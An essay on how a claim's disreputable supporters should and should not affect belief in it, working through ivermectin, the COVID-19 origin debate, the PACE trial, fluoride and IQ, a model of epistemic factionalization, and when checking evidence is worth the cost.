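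The Surgisphere case shows that the politics of a result reveal little about the quality of its data. The company's data first made ivermectin look extremely effective against COVID-19. A month later, they appeared in a *Lancet* paper reporting that hydroxychloroquine, which the same campaigners also favored, killed patients. The World Health Organization paused its hydroxychloroquine trial the next day. Anyone who trusted the paper because it embarrassed the campaigners was relying on a database that Australian hospitals told reporters they had never heard of. The journal retracted the paper within weeks, and it was never evidence against hydroxychloroquine, although the drug doesn't work against COVID-19.

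In both cases, people found the problem by looking at the records or asking hospitals about them. One of those who exposed Elgazzar was a medical student, with far weaker credentials than Elgazzar or Kory.

### What gave the advocates away

The neighbour could still have learned a good deal about the campaigners, mostly from how they handled evidence rather than from their politics. Alexander's most damaging observation about ivmmeta.com is that it put a special warning under two of the 30 studies, telling readers not to trust them. These were the Colombian trial of 400 people in *JAMA*, a leading medical journal, and TOGETHER, the two big professional trials that had found no benefit. The warnings were detailed, and one raised a real concern, that TOGETHER might have put more patients into one group than the other in weeks when different variants were spreading. But the website put no warning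 under the study with the partly invented control group or the one that gave the drug to people who weren't ill.

Suppose an even-handed reviewer would produce such a pattern 5% of the time, perhaps because big trials attract more scrutiny, and a partisan one would produce it 50% of the time. Seeing the pattern should then lower the neighbour's trust in the website from 50% to 9%, a bigger drop than the activist's phone-mast posts caused in his trust in her. He can check for the pattern without knowing any medicine, by counting the studies that get harsh treatment and noting their results.

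The website links to every study, publishes its rules for choosing outcomes and answers its critics at length, all of which Anderson would count towards responsibility. Bitterman's team found its trials using a database of ivermectin trials from the same group, so the website's list of studies was useful even to people who rejected its conclusions. But those conclusions hardly change with new evidence. CovidAnalysis' *Ivermectin for COVID-19* (2024), the website's own summary, still put the reduction in risk from early treatment at 61%, after every large trial in the table had reported. Adding a big trial to dozens of small and often unsound ones, and counting them in much the same way, does not change the average much.

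Kory and some of his allies behaved similarly. In August 2022, five months after TOGETHER appeared in print, *Regular Use of Ivermectin as Prophylaxis for COVID-19* (Kerr, Baldi and colleagues, 2022), which Kory co-authored, reported that regular users of the drug were up to 92% less likely to die of COVID-19. The study followed 88,012 people but did not assign anyone to take ivermectin. Such comparisons tend to make a drug look more effective than it is, because someone who dies in the first few weeks cannot become a regular user. Earlier that year, the journal *Cureus* had corrected a previous paper by several of the same people because they had not declared all their interests. The lead author, Lucy Kerr, was a paid consultant for a company that makes ivermectin, although the campaigners had spent two years warning the public about researchers who take money from drug companies.

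## Checking whether true claims are being dismissed because of their supporters

People who rejected ivermectin because of who promoted it turned out to be right about the drug, but the same habit can lead them to reject a sound claim. They are unlikely to notice the mistake, because hardly anyone looks for evidence in favour of a disreputable idea. Distrusted supporters have argued that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, that researchers misreported a British trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, and that fluoride lowers children's IQ. A supporter's untrustworthiness is at most a reason to ignore their support, so in each case one can ask whether people instead treated that support as evidence against the claim.

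### A laboratory origin for COVID-19

The first known outbreak of COVID-19 began in December 2019 in Wuhan, a Chinese city with a leading laboratory for bat coronaviruses, the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The virus may have reached people from animals, as the SARS virus did in 2002. Or it may have infected someone during research. This wouldn't require genetic engineering, since a worker could have caught a natural virus while handling samples.

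In February 2020 Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, said that the laboratory was a possible source. The *Washington Post* accused him in a headline of repeating a debunked conspiracy theory. The same week 27 scientists published a letter in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". Peter Daszak, who had organised the letter, ran EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that had passed American research money to the Wuhan Institute. The letter didn't disclose this. In March five virologists wrote in *Nature Medicine* that they did not think any laboratory scenario was plausible. A congressional committee later published private messages showing that some of the five had thought a laboratory escape likely only weeks earlier. Those virologists say that further evidence changed their minds, which may be true, but readers of the article couldn't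 have known that they had thought otherwise so recently.

Cotton's support for the claim of a laboratory origin should have barely changed anyone's estimate of whether it was true, because a politician who wanted to blame China would probably have suspected the laboratory whether or not it was the source. The scientists' letter against the claim deserved a little more weight, though the signatories had not seen the laboratory's records. If someone gave a laboratory origin a 20% chance, and thought scientists would write such a letter 90% of the time after a natural outbreak and 70% of the time after an accident, the letter should have lowered their estimate to about 16%. Much of the press treated the chance as close to zero, and from February to May 2021 Facebook removed posts saying that the virus was man-made.

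In May 2021, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that a lab leak and natural spillover both remained viable explanations for the origin of COVID-19. That same month, President Biden ordered the intelligence agencies to look again, and the *Washington Post* corrected a 2020 headline that had called the lab-leak theory debunked. The evidence about the virus had barely changed since the previous spring, but Donald Trump had left office and the people raising the question were more widely respected.

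Most of the scientific evidence published since then points to an animal origin. Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026) describes two 2022 papers in *Science* that found the earliest known cases clustered around the Huanan market in Wuhan. A 2024 paper in *Cell* found that the virus and wild animals that can catch it had been in the same small part of the market. Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist who worked on these studies, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that the first cluster would appear at the market by coincidence if the virus had come from a laboratory.

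That figure is only as reliable as the map of early cases. Doctors at first looked for cases partly among people with links to the market, so the search may have helped to produce the pattern. Worobey's team answered that patients with no known link to the market also lived near it. If there is still a 10% chance that the search would have produced the pattern wherever the virus came from, the pattern is about 10 times as likely with a market origin as with a laboratory one, instead of 10,000 times. Someone who started at even odds should then be 91% confident in a market origin, or 99% confident if the chance is 1%. Critics add that Wuhan's disease control centre, which had also worked with bats, moved to a building near the market that December, and that Jesse Bloom, a virologist, found no trace of the virus in nearly all the market swabs rich in raccoon dog material.

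The evidence that SARS-CoV-2 came from a laboratory accident is circumstantial. In 2018 EcoHealth Alliance, with the Wuhan Institute of Virology as a partner, proposed a project that included adding a furin cleavage site to bat coronaviruses. This site helps a virus enter human cells. SARS-CoV-2 has this feature, which its closest known relatives lack. But an American defence agency turned the proposal down, nobody has shown that the work went ahead anyway, and other coronaviruses have evolved the same feature naturally.

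China has withheld evidence that could support either an animal origin or a laboratory accident. According to WHO (2025), its expert group on the origins of new pathogens (SAGO) asked for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail about the animals on sale in Wuhan, and information about the laboratories' work and safety, and China has provided none of it. Officials would have wanted to hide a laboratory accident, but also an outbreak that began in a badly policed trade in live wild animals. If they would have been about as secretive either way, the secrecy has a likelihood ratio near 1. Because of the secrecy, outsiders have also had little chance to find an infected animal or an incriminating laboratory record, so the absence of either is only weak evidence against the corresponding origin.

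SAGO's 27 members concluded in June 2025 that the available evidence favours an animal origin for SARS-CoV-2, but that nobody can be certain without the missing data. Health Policy Watch's *Animal source most likely origin of SARS-CoV2 but findings inconclusive* reports that the group also found little support for deliberate manipulation of the virus. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID’s origins* reports that 23 of the 27 repeated their view in *Nature* in early 2026. In a 2024 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, 168 experts put the probability that the pandemic began with a research accident at 21% on average.

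Several American intelligence agencies, by contrast, favour a laboratory origin for COVID. The CIA reached that judgement in January 2025, but with low confidence, which Fortune (2025) explains as a sign that the evidence was deficient, inconclusive or contradictory. Its analysts had finished the assessment under the Biden administration, so it wasn't made to please Trump. Manila Bulletin's *The CIA believes COVID most likely originated from a lab* notes that the Energy Department had reached the same view in 2023, also with low confidence, and that the FBI's director had called a laboratory escape most likely. The agencies share much of their information, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

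The lab-leak hypothesis now has the White House's support, which is no better a reason to believe it than Cotton's support was to reject it. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory as the true origin of COVID. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, released documents titled *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID* and accused Anthony Fauci of helping to suppress the truth. DiResta (2026), in *Tulsi Gabbard’s Fauci Files Don’t Prove What She Says They Prove*, reviewed the files and found no assessment that research funded by Fauci's institute had caused the pandemic. Officials had considered him as an outside reviewer of their report on the virus's origins but rejected him because he would appear to have a conflict of interest. DiResta is a severe critic of Gabbard, but she cites each document by number, so readers can check her claims.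 She also says that a laboratory accident remains plausible.

Some defenders of a natural origin still call the lab-leak hypothesis a conspiracy theory. The University of Sydney's *COVID conspiracies are threatening efforts to prepare for the next pandemic* (2025) blames "false balance" in news reports for fuelling conspiracy theories. That complaint is fair about claims that Fauci started the pandemic, but it doesn't fit the lab-leak hypothesis, which SAGO could not rule out in the report the article cites.

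### The PACE trial

Myalgic encephalomyelitis, also called chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), is a long-term illness in which even slight exertion can make people much worse. In a British trial called PACE, 641 patients received specialist medical care, and most also received one of three therapies: graded exercise, which increases activity step by step; cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT); or pacing, which means staying within the limits the illness sets. In 2011 the researchers reported in *The Lancet* that graded exercise and CBT worked moderately well. In 2013 they reported that 22% of patients had recovered with each.

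Patients objected almost at once. Many rejected the theory behind the two therapies, that fear of activity and loss of fitness kept people ill. Some researchers reported abuse and threats, and newspapers wrote about militants. On Australian radio, *The Lancet*'s editor described the critics as a small, organised and damaging group.

Anyone could check one of the critics' main objections using only the published papers. To enter the trial, a patient had to score 65 or less out of 100 on a questionnaire about physical function. The researchers' original plan required a score of at least 85 for recovery, but the 2013 paper required only 60. A patient could begin at 65, drop to 60 and still meet that part of the definition of recovery. Since doctors could verify this themselves, the critics' manners should not have affected how seriously they took it. A doctor who had only heard that activists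 called the trial flawed could reasonably have ignored the claim, since the activists might have said the same about any trial with this result.

Alem Matthees, a patient in Australia, asked for the anonymised data in 2014. Queen Mary University of London refused, partly because of what activists might do with it. In 2016 a tribunal ordered the university to hand over the data and called its account of the activists' behaviour "grossly exaggerated". The only evidence of that behaviour before the tribunal was that someone had heckled one of the researchers at a seminar.

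The researchers then published the improvement rates according to their original plan, and Matthees and three colleagues did the same for recovery.

| Treatment | Improved, as published | Improved, original plan | Recovered, as published | Recovered, original plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist care alone | 45% | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| With pacing | 42% | 9% | 8% | 2% |
| With CBT | 59% | 20% | 22% | 7% |
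| With graded exercise | 61% | 21% | 22% | 4% |

Chance could explain the remaining differences in recovery. But twice as many patients still improved with exercise or CBT as with specialist care alone. However, the patients knew which therapy they were getting and rated their own health, which was also the weakness of PRINCIPLE's finding on recovery. At follow-up after about two and a half years, the groups no longer clearly differed, though some patients had received other treatment by then.

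The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's health service, had recommended both therapies in 2007. In October 2021 it told doctors not to offer programmes with fixed increases in exercise, and to offer CBT only to help patients live with the illness. It rated the evidence for these therapies as low or very low quality. The dispute continues. *The Lancet* did not retract the PACE paper, and the PACE researchers say that their oversight committees approved the changes to the main analysis before anyone examined the results. In 2023, about 50 specialists accused NICE of mishandling the evidence.

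The critics' reputation was part of the university's case for withholding the data that settled the argument about recovery, and so seems to have delayed their release by several years. Patients' trust is still low. In a survey of 5,424 people by the charity Action for ME, three quarters had lost trust in public institutions (Cheston, 2026, *The Cost of Neglect*). People with the worst experiences may have been the most likely to reply, and the survey can't separate the effect of PACE from that of everything else that happened to them. Monbiot (2026), in *Inconvenient People*, calls the treatment of these patients a scandal.

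### Fluoride and children's IQ

American cities began adding fluoride to drinking water in 1945 to prevent tooth decay. The John Birch Society, an anti-communist group, called this a communist plot, and the idea became a joke. In the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a deranged general starts a nuclear war because he believes it. But whether fluoridation is a plot, whether a lot of fluoride harms children's brains, and whether the usual amount does are separate questions. The Birch Society would have opposed fluoridation whatever it did to children, so its opposition isn't evidence on either medical question.

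American authorities recommend 0.7 milligrams of fluoride per litre of drinking water. In August 2024 the National Toxicology Program, a US government body, concluded with moderate confidence that levels above 1.5 milligrams per litre are associated with lower IQ in children. Of the 19 studies it rated as high quality, 18 found this association. None of the 19 were from the United States, where about 1.9 million people have water that naturally exceeds that level. The program said it had too little evidence to determine whether 0.7 milligrams per litre affects children's IQ.

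The campaigners' claim of suppression had some basis, because emails they obtained showed that health officials had held the report back in 2022. But the report was a review of studies already published in journals, where anyone could read them.

Scientists still disagree about whether fluoride at the levels usual in drinking water affects children's IQ. A meta-analysis in *JAMA Pediatrics* in January 2025 found that IQ was 1.63 points lower for each extra milligram of fluoride per litre of urine. But it found no association at water fluoride levels below 1.5 milligrams per litre. If the urine result held at low doses, an extra half a milligram per litre would lower a child's IQ by less than one point, which nobody would notice in one child but would matter across a country.

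In September 2024 a federal judge ruled under toxic chemicals law that fluoridating water at 0.7 milligrams per liter posed an unreasonable risk to children's IQ. He added that he had not concluded with certainty that the water was harmful. The summary of Natural News' *EPA fast-tracks fluoride review as evidence of harm to children mounts* (2026) reports the ruling without that caveat. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is now reviewing fluoride again. Its announcement, carried in Water Online's *EPA Hits Key Milestone In Expedited Review Of Fluoride*, links the review to the Trump administration's promise to "Make America Healthy Again".

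Three studies reported in 2026 add to the evidence. *Tracking 10,317 members of Wisconsin's high school class of 1957* (Brown, 2026) describes one in which people who grew up with fluoridated water scored no lower on IQ tests at 16, after adjustment for family background, and thought no less clearly later in life. *Does Fluoride in Drinking Water Actually Damage Your Brain?* (Prada, 2026) reports another, which found no link between decades of exposure and poorer cognition in nearly 2,500 adults. The third, funded by the National Institutes of Health, followed more than 2,500 American children. Those whose mothers had more fluoride from public water during pregnancy scored lower on fluid cognition (roughly, solving new problems), especially before age seven.

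These results may not conflict. The Wisconsin pupils were born around 1939, before any city added fluoride to its water, so that study can't show what added fluoride does before birth. The study of children can't show that fluoride caused the lower scores, because places with more fluoride in their water may differ in other ways. The plot is as unlikely as ever, harm at high doses is probable, and harm to unborn children at usual doses is an open question.

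The effect of the supporters' reputation is harder to judge here than with PACE. That reputation probably made the subject unattractive to American scientists, but they also had less reason to study high doses, which are more common in parts of China and India.

### Alexander's mistakes about ivermectin researchers

Someone who reads the studies can still judge them by the people associated with them. Scott Alexander did this at least twice in his 2021 review of the ivermectin trials, and later admitted it. After Alexandros Marinos published a 21-part rebuttal, Alexander read about half of it and replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Response To Alexandros Contra Me On Ivermectin*.

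His worst mistake concerned an Israeli trial by Biber and colleagues, which gave 47 patients ivermectin and 42 a placebo and measured how much virus they carried on the sixth day. Alexander had written that, as far as he could tell, the main result was negative and the researchers had "buried it". The result was positive, and they had reported it in the abstract. He had also implied that they dropped some patients to get a good result, mistakenly believing that Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz had accused them of this. According to Marinos, the researchers made the change with their ethics board's permission and before seeing any results. Alexander called his errors egregious and apologised.

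Flavio Cadegiani, a Brazilian doctor, had run several trials of unusual treatments. Alexander wrongly linked him to a scandal over a Brazilian government app that supposedly recommended ivermectin to everybody. The app cited Cadegiani's research, but he had not helped make the app and had criticised it. Alexander thinks he himself may have copied the mistake from a blog or misread a translated article. He also accepted that he had probably gone too far in choosing details that made Cadegiani look odd.

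One of Cadegiani's trials contains data that look impossible, and Alexander still treats this as some evidence against the others. That is reasonable because it concerns how Cadegiani produces data. The story about the app would have been weak evidence about the trials even if it had been true.

Both mistakes made ivermectin's supporters look worse, as did Alexander's incorrect statement that a journal had retracted an Argentine paper, which it had only taken down for a few days. This pattern is weak evidence of bias, because Marinos was looking for errors of that kind and had little reason to report any that favoured ivermectin. The errors also had little effect on Alexander's conclusion, since he and Marinos agree that the remaining studies favour the drug whichever ones a reader excludes, but disagree about why.

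### How distrust joins unrelated beliefs together

If Alexander's mistakes came from distrust, he was doing what most people do, which is to believe those they think have been right before. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) uses a computer model of what happens when everybody follows this rule to explain why people who disagree about one question so often disagree about unrelated ones.

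In a simple model, doctors choose between two pills. They all know that the old pill works half the time. The new one is slightly better, but they don't know whether it is better or worse. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that it is better. In every round, the doctors who favour the new pill try it on some patients, and everyone sees all the results and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. If the doctors all trust one another, they always end up agreeing. Usually they agree on the truth, but sometimes unlucky results lead the whole group to give up on the new pill, and then nobody tests it again.

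Weatherall and O'Connor then made the doctors doubt results from people who disagree with them. When a doctor hears a report of some evidence E, his confidence that E really happened is:

P(E after the report) = 1 − d × m × (1 − P(E before the report)), or 0 if that is negative

Here d is the distance between the doctor's belief and the reporter's, and m sets how quickly trust falls with distance. The doctor works out what he would believe if E had happened and if it hadn't, then averages the two, using this confidence as the weight.

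Suppose a doctor thought E was 75% likely before hearing a report that it happened, and m, the multiplier on the distance d between his belief and the source's, is 2. If the source shares his belief exactly, the report makes him certain of E. At a distance of 0.25, his confidence rises to 87.5%. At 0.5, it stays at 75%. At 1, it falls to 50%, because he treats the report as evidence that E didn't happen. He is making the error of treating an unreliable source as reliably wrong. The researchers also ran a version in which doctors ignore reports once d × m reaches 1.

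The new part of the model is a second, unrelated question, such as whether a certain crop is safe. The distance between two people is now the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their beliefs on the two questions. For example, two people's beliefs might differ by 0.3 about the crop and 0.9 about the pill. If they judged each other only on the crop, they would listen to each other about it, because 0.3 is below the 0.5 cutoff. But their combined distance is 0.95, so each ignores or reverses the other's evidence about the crop because they disagree about the pill.

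Weatherall and O'Connor ran each combination of settings 1,024 times. When the distrust level m was no more than about 0.71, all agents kept at least a little influence on one another, and the group ended in agreement. As m rose above that, stable camps became more common. The agents' beliefs on the two questions also matched more closely than when they judged each question separately, both when half the group began certain of one answer to the first question and half certain of the other, and when everyone began with random beliefs on both. The same happened with three questions, though usually less strongly. With two questions, the match weakened at very high levels of distrust because the group split into four camps, one for each combination of answers.

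Distrust also made the group less accurate. In the model, only people who believed in the better option kept testing it, so those who were wrong ignored the people with the most useful evidence. A very small amount of distrust helped slightly, apparently because it stopped the group from settling on an answer too soon.

Nobody in the model lies, engages in motivated reasoning or belongs to a party, so a group can come to hold a strange mix of beliefs without a shared ideology or unusual gullibility. When the group starts out divided on the first question, it is a matter of chance which side ends up right about the second. Within the model, knowing that a camp is wrong about the pill therefore doesn't help predict whether it is wrong about the crop.

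In the model, unlike in real movements, every agent reports honest, unbiased results, so listening to others always helps. Weatherall and O'Connor accept that distrust can help when some people spread falsehoods on purpose. They also point out that groups could come together if people judged each other by the question on which they agree most. They offer the model as one possible explanation of how factions form. It gives the neighbour a reason to ask how the activist came by her belief about phone masts. If she accepted it because her friends did, he learns less from it about how well she reads a trial than he would if she had studied the evidence and misjudged it.

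People let politics affect whom they trust, even on neutral subjects. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2019), which Weatherall and O'Connor cite, participants sorted geometric shapes and could see how well others did. They were less willing to rely on someone with a good record if that person's politics differed from theirs.

### Testimonial injustice

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of a prejudice, usually about the kind of person the speaker is. Her main example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury disbelieves Tom Robinson, a Black man falsely accused of rape, despite strong evidence that he is telling the truth. The jurors wrong Robinson as someone who knows things, and they also fail to learn what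 he could have told them.

Doubting someone because of their record isn't unjust in this sense, even if the doubt turns out to be mistaken. The activist repeated a figure after a doctor had corrected it, so the neighbour does her no injustice by doubting her. The ME/CFS patients come closer to Fricker's case. Many doctors already thought they misunderstood their own illness, so the patients' objections to a statistical threshold could look like a symptom. Senator Cotton had a national audience and a party behind him, so he had much weaker grounds for complaint, although the *Post* was wrong about what he had said.

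### Signs of an excessive discount

Anyone whose confidence in a claim falls below the prior should be able to give a reason, such as failed trials. Going from 20% to 1% requires evidence about 25 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. In February 2020, neither a senator's support for the laboratory hypothesis nor a letter from scientists without access to the records was nearly that strong as evidence against it. If the neighbour can't say why his confidence fell below the prior, the reason was probably dislike of the claim's supporters.

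A reader can also test himself by comparing his reactions to the same finding on different sites. HealthDay's *Study Raises New Questions About Fluoride Exposure During Pregnancy* and Natural News' *Could Drinking Water Affect Babies’ Brain Development?* (2026) both report that, in a study of more than 2,500 American children, more fluoride before birth was associated with lower scores. Natural News is an alternative-health site that has promoted many conspiracy theories, and it filed its article under "poison" and "toxins". Neither site helped collect the data, so a reader who finds the study interesting on one and absurd on the other is judging the site rather than the study. The site's record still matters for anything it adds or leaves out.

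Objections that never address the data are the easiest sign to spot in a public argument. Someone who defends the PACE trial by describing its critics' emails hasn't answered the criticism that its recovery threshold for physical function, 60, was lower than its entry threshold, 65. One can mark each sentence of a rebuttal as about the people or about the evidence. If nearly all of them are about the people when the evidence is available, the writer may not have looked at it. This test works only if the movement has offered evidence for its claim.

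### Why these cases give no base rate

People who promote a rejected claim often list earlier ones that turned out to be right. Such lists can't show how often this happens, because people remember the true claims better than the false ones. Suppose movements have taken up 1,000 disreputable claims, of which 20 are true. Writers later retell half of the true ones as examples of wrongful dismissal and 1% of the false ones as curiosities. Someone who reads about these 10 true claims and roughly 10 false ones would think that half of all such claims are true, when the real figure is 2%.

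Even these cases vindicate the movements less than they may seem to. PACE's critics were largely right, but the origin of COVID-19 is unknown, and most specialists think it came from animals. The fluoride research supports claims of harm only at doses well above those that most American campaigners were fighting.

Many other cases are seldom retold. In the 1970s members of the John Birch Society also campaigned for laetrile, a substance from apricot kernels, as a cancer treatment that the authorities were keeping from patients. American researchers tested it on 178 patients and reported in 1982 that it had no useful effect on the cancer and that some patients had come close to cyanide poisoning. To estimate how often such movements are right, someone would have to list the claims when movements first took them up, before anyone knew which were true, and follow all of them.

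## Deciding how much of the evidence to examine

The activist now tells her neighbour that ivermectin treats cancer if people take it with mebendazole, another deworming drug, and she sends him a study in which 84% of patients benefited. Next year she will have another claim. He can decide in a few minutes how much to discount her word, but reading one study properly takes an evening, and reviewing a whole field takes weeks. He needs a way to decide when that discount is enough.

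### A quarrel about long reviews

Scott Alexander wrote about 25,000 words on ivermectin and COVID-19. In 2023 Chris Kavanagh, an academic who co-hosts a podcast about internet gurus, made fun of him for it on Twitter. As Alexander understood him, Kavanagh thought that doctors would have adopted the drug if good studies had supported it, and that weighing the evidence at such length implied that there was something to weigh.

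Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism* that about thirty studies had supported the drug and several countries had adopted it. Someone who knew this and met only mockery had no reason to change their mind. As a teenager, Alexander had believed a book about a lost civilisation like Atlantis. He learned to dive, visited a site where the book said there were underwater pyramids, and saw what looked like them. Sceptics' websites told him that believers were stupid or racist, but none explained that natural processes can produce rocks that look artificial. He took five years to work this out, and thinks a few more insults would have strengthened his belief out of spite.

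This is one man's memory, and he eventually changed his mind, so it can't show how often dismissal drives people towards conspiracy theories. But it fits Brooks's account of how rude experts make people suspicious.

Alexander also thinks that reviewing a settled question is good practice. Readers can check their answers against the experts', and they will need the skill when nobody can tell them the answer. Alexander had recently wanted to know whether a severe premenstrual disorder occurs only in some cultures. He found one magazine article on each side, each citing about five studies and blaming the opposite view on sexism.

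The computer scientist Scott Aaronson agreed with much of this but saw some truth in Kavanagh's position. Every day he gets emails from people who wrongly think they have solved P versus NP, the most famous open problem in his field. He can't write each of them 25,000 words, so he has to decide quickly that someone "seems like an idiot". Another commenter worried that taking one conspiracy theory seriously might make readers more inclined to believe the next.

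Alexander answered in a second post on Astral Codex Ten that senators and several governments had already endorsed ivermectin, so a critical review could hardly make it more respectable. He advises people to trust experts over their own judgment almost always, but he thinks "trust the experts" is easy to exploit because everyone claims to have the experts on their side. His example is a *New York Times* article that reported that only 36% of economists supported school vouchers. Only 19% opposed them, and the rest were unsure or didn't answer.

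Aaronson and Alexander were mostly talking about different uses of time. A long reply to one email reaches one correspondent, who probably won't accept it. Alexander wrote his review once, and if it saved 10,000 readers two hours each, it saved 20,000 hours. So it makes sense for a few people to write careful refutations and for everybody else to read or rely on them. Kavanagh's shortcut is fine for someone with no time, but less so for a writer with a large audience who chooses to discuss the subject without explaining what is wrong with the evidence.

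### When not to listen with an open mind

Aaronson ignores arguments because he is busy, but in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, the philosopher Jeremy Fantl argues that people should often ignore them even when they have time. By his definition, someone is open-minded towards an argument if they are willing to lose confidence in their own view after they have spent time on the argument, found every step convincing and failed to find a flaw. Sometimes people shouldn't be open-minded in this sense. For example, a pupil who can't find the mistake in a trick proof that 1 equals 0 still knows that it doesn't.

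Fantl thinks the same holds for controversial subjects. Someone untrained in statistics would probably find a misleading statistical argument convincing, so his being convinced is weak evidence that the argument is sound. If he already knows the conclusion is false, Fantl says, he shouldn't hear the argument with an open mind. Hearing it with a closed mind is often insincere, disrespectful or useless, so in many cases he shouldn't engage at all.

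Suppose the neighbour gives a claim a 1% chance of being true, and his failure to find a flaw in the case for it has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, like the half-skilled reader's approval of a trial in the earlier example. His confidence should then rise only to 1.5%. On Fantl's view it should not rise at all, but the difference hardly matters. More importantly, Fantl's argument applies only to people who know the claim is false. In early 2021 nobody knew that ivermectin failed against COVID-19, so nobody could use his argument to justify ignoring the trials.

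McCormick (2023), in *Engaging with "Fringe" Beliefs*, is more willing to talk with people who hold fringe beliefs, meaning beliefs that plenty of accessible evidence shows to be false, such as that the earth is flat. The philosopher Quassim Cassam holds that people have a duty to answer even crackpot challenges to what they know, but McCormick replies that this neglects the time it takes. She thinks whether to engage depends on the believer's background and motives, the harm the belief does, how far it might spread, and how close the two people are. In her view, a good friend who took up QAnon after losing his job and spending months alone deserves a conversation, but a politician who lies about election fraud doesn't.

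McCormick recommends a closed-minded conversation, in which she would listen and ask how her friend came to the belief without treating it as something that might be true. Fantl objects that this changes minds only when the listener seems more open-minded than they are. McCormick compares the conversation to talking with a heroin user, which doesn't require pretending that heroin might be good for him. But she grants that a conversation about beliefs looks more like a shared inquiry, and that people are less likely to reconsider if they are told at the outset that their view is obviously false.

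The neighbour can avoid being insincere by telling the activist that he doubts the cancer claim but hasn't ruled it out. That is true, because hardly anybody has tested the claim in patients, so it isn't a fringe belief in McCormick's sense. He can also spend an hour asking how she came to believe it without devoting an evening to reading her studies.

### What a check is worth

Checking the evidence is worth the trouble if:

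Chance that the check changes a decision × gain from the better decision > cost of the check

The gain from checking is an average over the occasions when it changes the decision, including any when the reader misunderstands the study and makes a worse decision. If no finding could change what someone does, checking is useful to them only as practice or entertainment. The neighbour is healthy and has nothing to decide, so he can apply the discount and stop there.

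The rule also supports Aaronson. Suppose one emailed proof in a million is right, and finding it would be worth 100,000 hours of his time. Each email is then worth six minutes, which is long enough to look for the usual mistakes.

Suppose a woman's doctor has recommended chemotherapy, but she is inclined to try the two worm drugs first. The delay would shorten her life by six months on average, and there is a 30% chance that going through the study would change her mind. Spending an evening reading it would therefore gain her 1.8 months of life on average. Another patient, who will have chemotherapy whatever the study found, gains nothing by reading it to make that decision. If she wonders about taking the drugs as well, ten minutes with her oncologist would probably help her more than the paper.

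Some real patients face the first woman's choice. An oncologist told KFF Health News (*US Cancer Institute Studying Ivermectin's 'Ability To Kill Cancer Cells'*) that a colleague's patient had given up highly effective treatment in favour of ivermectin. ABC News' *Some cancer patients turn to ivermectin despite lack of evidence it works* (2026) reports a study that found prescriptions for the drug among cancer patients more than doubled in the first half of 2025. The increase followed a podcast on which the actor Mel Gibson said that three friends had recovered from advanced cancer.

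A journalist can copy the 84% figure into a short item or spend a day on the paper, at a cost of $500. If a careless item would lead two of her 200,000 readers to put off treatment, and each would lose health worth $50,000, the harm is $100,000. The day is worth spending if it has at least a 0.5% chance of changing what she writes.

For a funder, checking a claim may mean paying for a trial. Suppose ivermectin has a 2% chance of working, a $20 million trial would detect the benefit 80% of the time, and the benefit would be worth $5 billion. The trial's expected value is then $80 million, four times its price. But if the same money could test a drug with a 6% chance of working and the same potential benefit, that trial's expected value would be $240 million. The cost of the ivermectin trial is therefore the value of the best alternative the funder gives up.

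In January 2026 Anthony Letai, director of America's National Cancer Institute, said that the institute was studying whether ivermectin can kill cancer cells, partly because of public interest in the drug. One of the institute's scientists told KFF Health News that this took money from more promising work. Jay Bhattacharya, who heads the National Institutes of Health, argued that the agency must take a belief seriously if many people hold it.

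Popularity doesn't make the drug more likely to work, but it raises the value of finding out. If a trial that found no benefit brought 500 patients a year back to effective treatment, it could be worth paying for even if the drug were almost certainly useless. That argument supports a trial in patients, but the institute's study is laboratory work, and Letai himself said that researchers had studied the drug before. As Scientific American points out, nobody could apply the findings to patients without further studies, so the institute's study would justify few changes in treatment.

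### The threshold for acting

People often have to act while a claim is still uncertain. How probable it needs to be depends on what they lose if they act on it and it is false, and what they gain if it is true:

Threshold = loss if false / (loss if false + gain if true)

Suppose three patients all think each of the two drugs has a 2% chance of working. The table shows their gains and losses in days of life, counting side effects, expense and trouble as lost days. The figures are invented.

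| Decision | Gain if the drugs work | Loss if they don't | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take them instead of chemotherapy | 30 days, from avoiding its side effects | 180 days | 86% |
| Take them alongside chemotherapy | 180 days | 10 days | 5% |
| Take them when no other treatment is left | 180 days | 2 days | 1.1% |

Only the patient with no other treatment should take the worm drugs. She isn't more gullible than the others, and she needn't think the drugs will work. But many other remedies also have a 2% chance, and she can't take them all. If she could join a trial of a new drug with a 10% chance, taking the worm drugs might make her lose that place.

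The losses also need careful assessment, because ivermectin's good safety record comes from small doses. The approved dose for someone who weighs 75 kg is a single dose of 15 mg, according to Science-Based Medicine's *Can ivermectin and mebendazole treat cancer*. Patients in the activist's study received capsules containing 25 mg of ivermectin, to take once or twice a day for up to six months. Very high doses can cause seizures or coma. ABC News reports that calls to American poison centres about ivermectin doubled between 2024 and 2025.

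People tend to let the stakes affect their estimate of the probability. A doctor who fears that patients will abandon chemotherapy may tell them that the drugs certainly don't work. A dying man's family may decide that the drugs probably work, because he has nothing to lose. Both could defend their advice and still put the probability at 2%.

### The 84% study

The activist sent *Real-World Clinical Outcomes of Ivermectin and Mebendazole in Cancer Patients*, by Nicolas Hulscher, Peter McCullough, Harvey Risch and others. They posted it online in April 2026, and the journal *Anticancer Research* published it in June. It follows 197 people with various cancers who got the capsules through The Wellness Company's online service. The patients filled in a questionnaire at the start, and 122 filled in another about six months later. Of these, 33% reported no current evidence of disease, 16% reported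 that their cancer had shrunk and 36% reported that it was stable. Together, these three groups make up the "clinical benefit ratio" of 84%.

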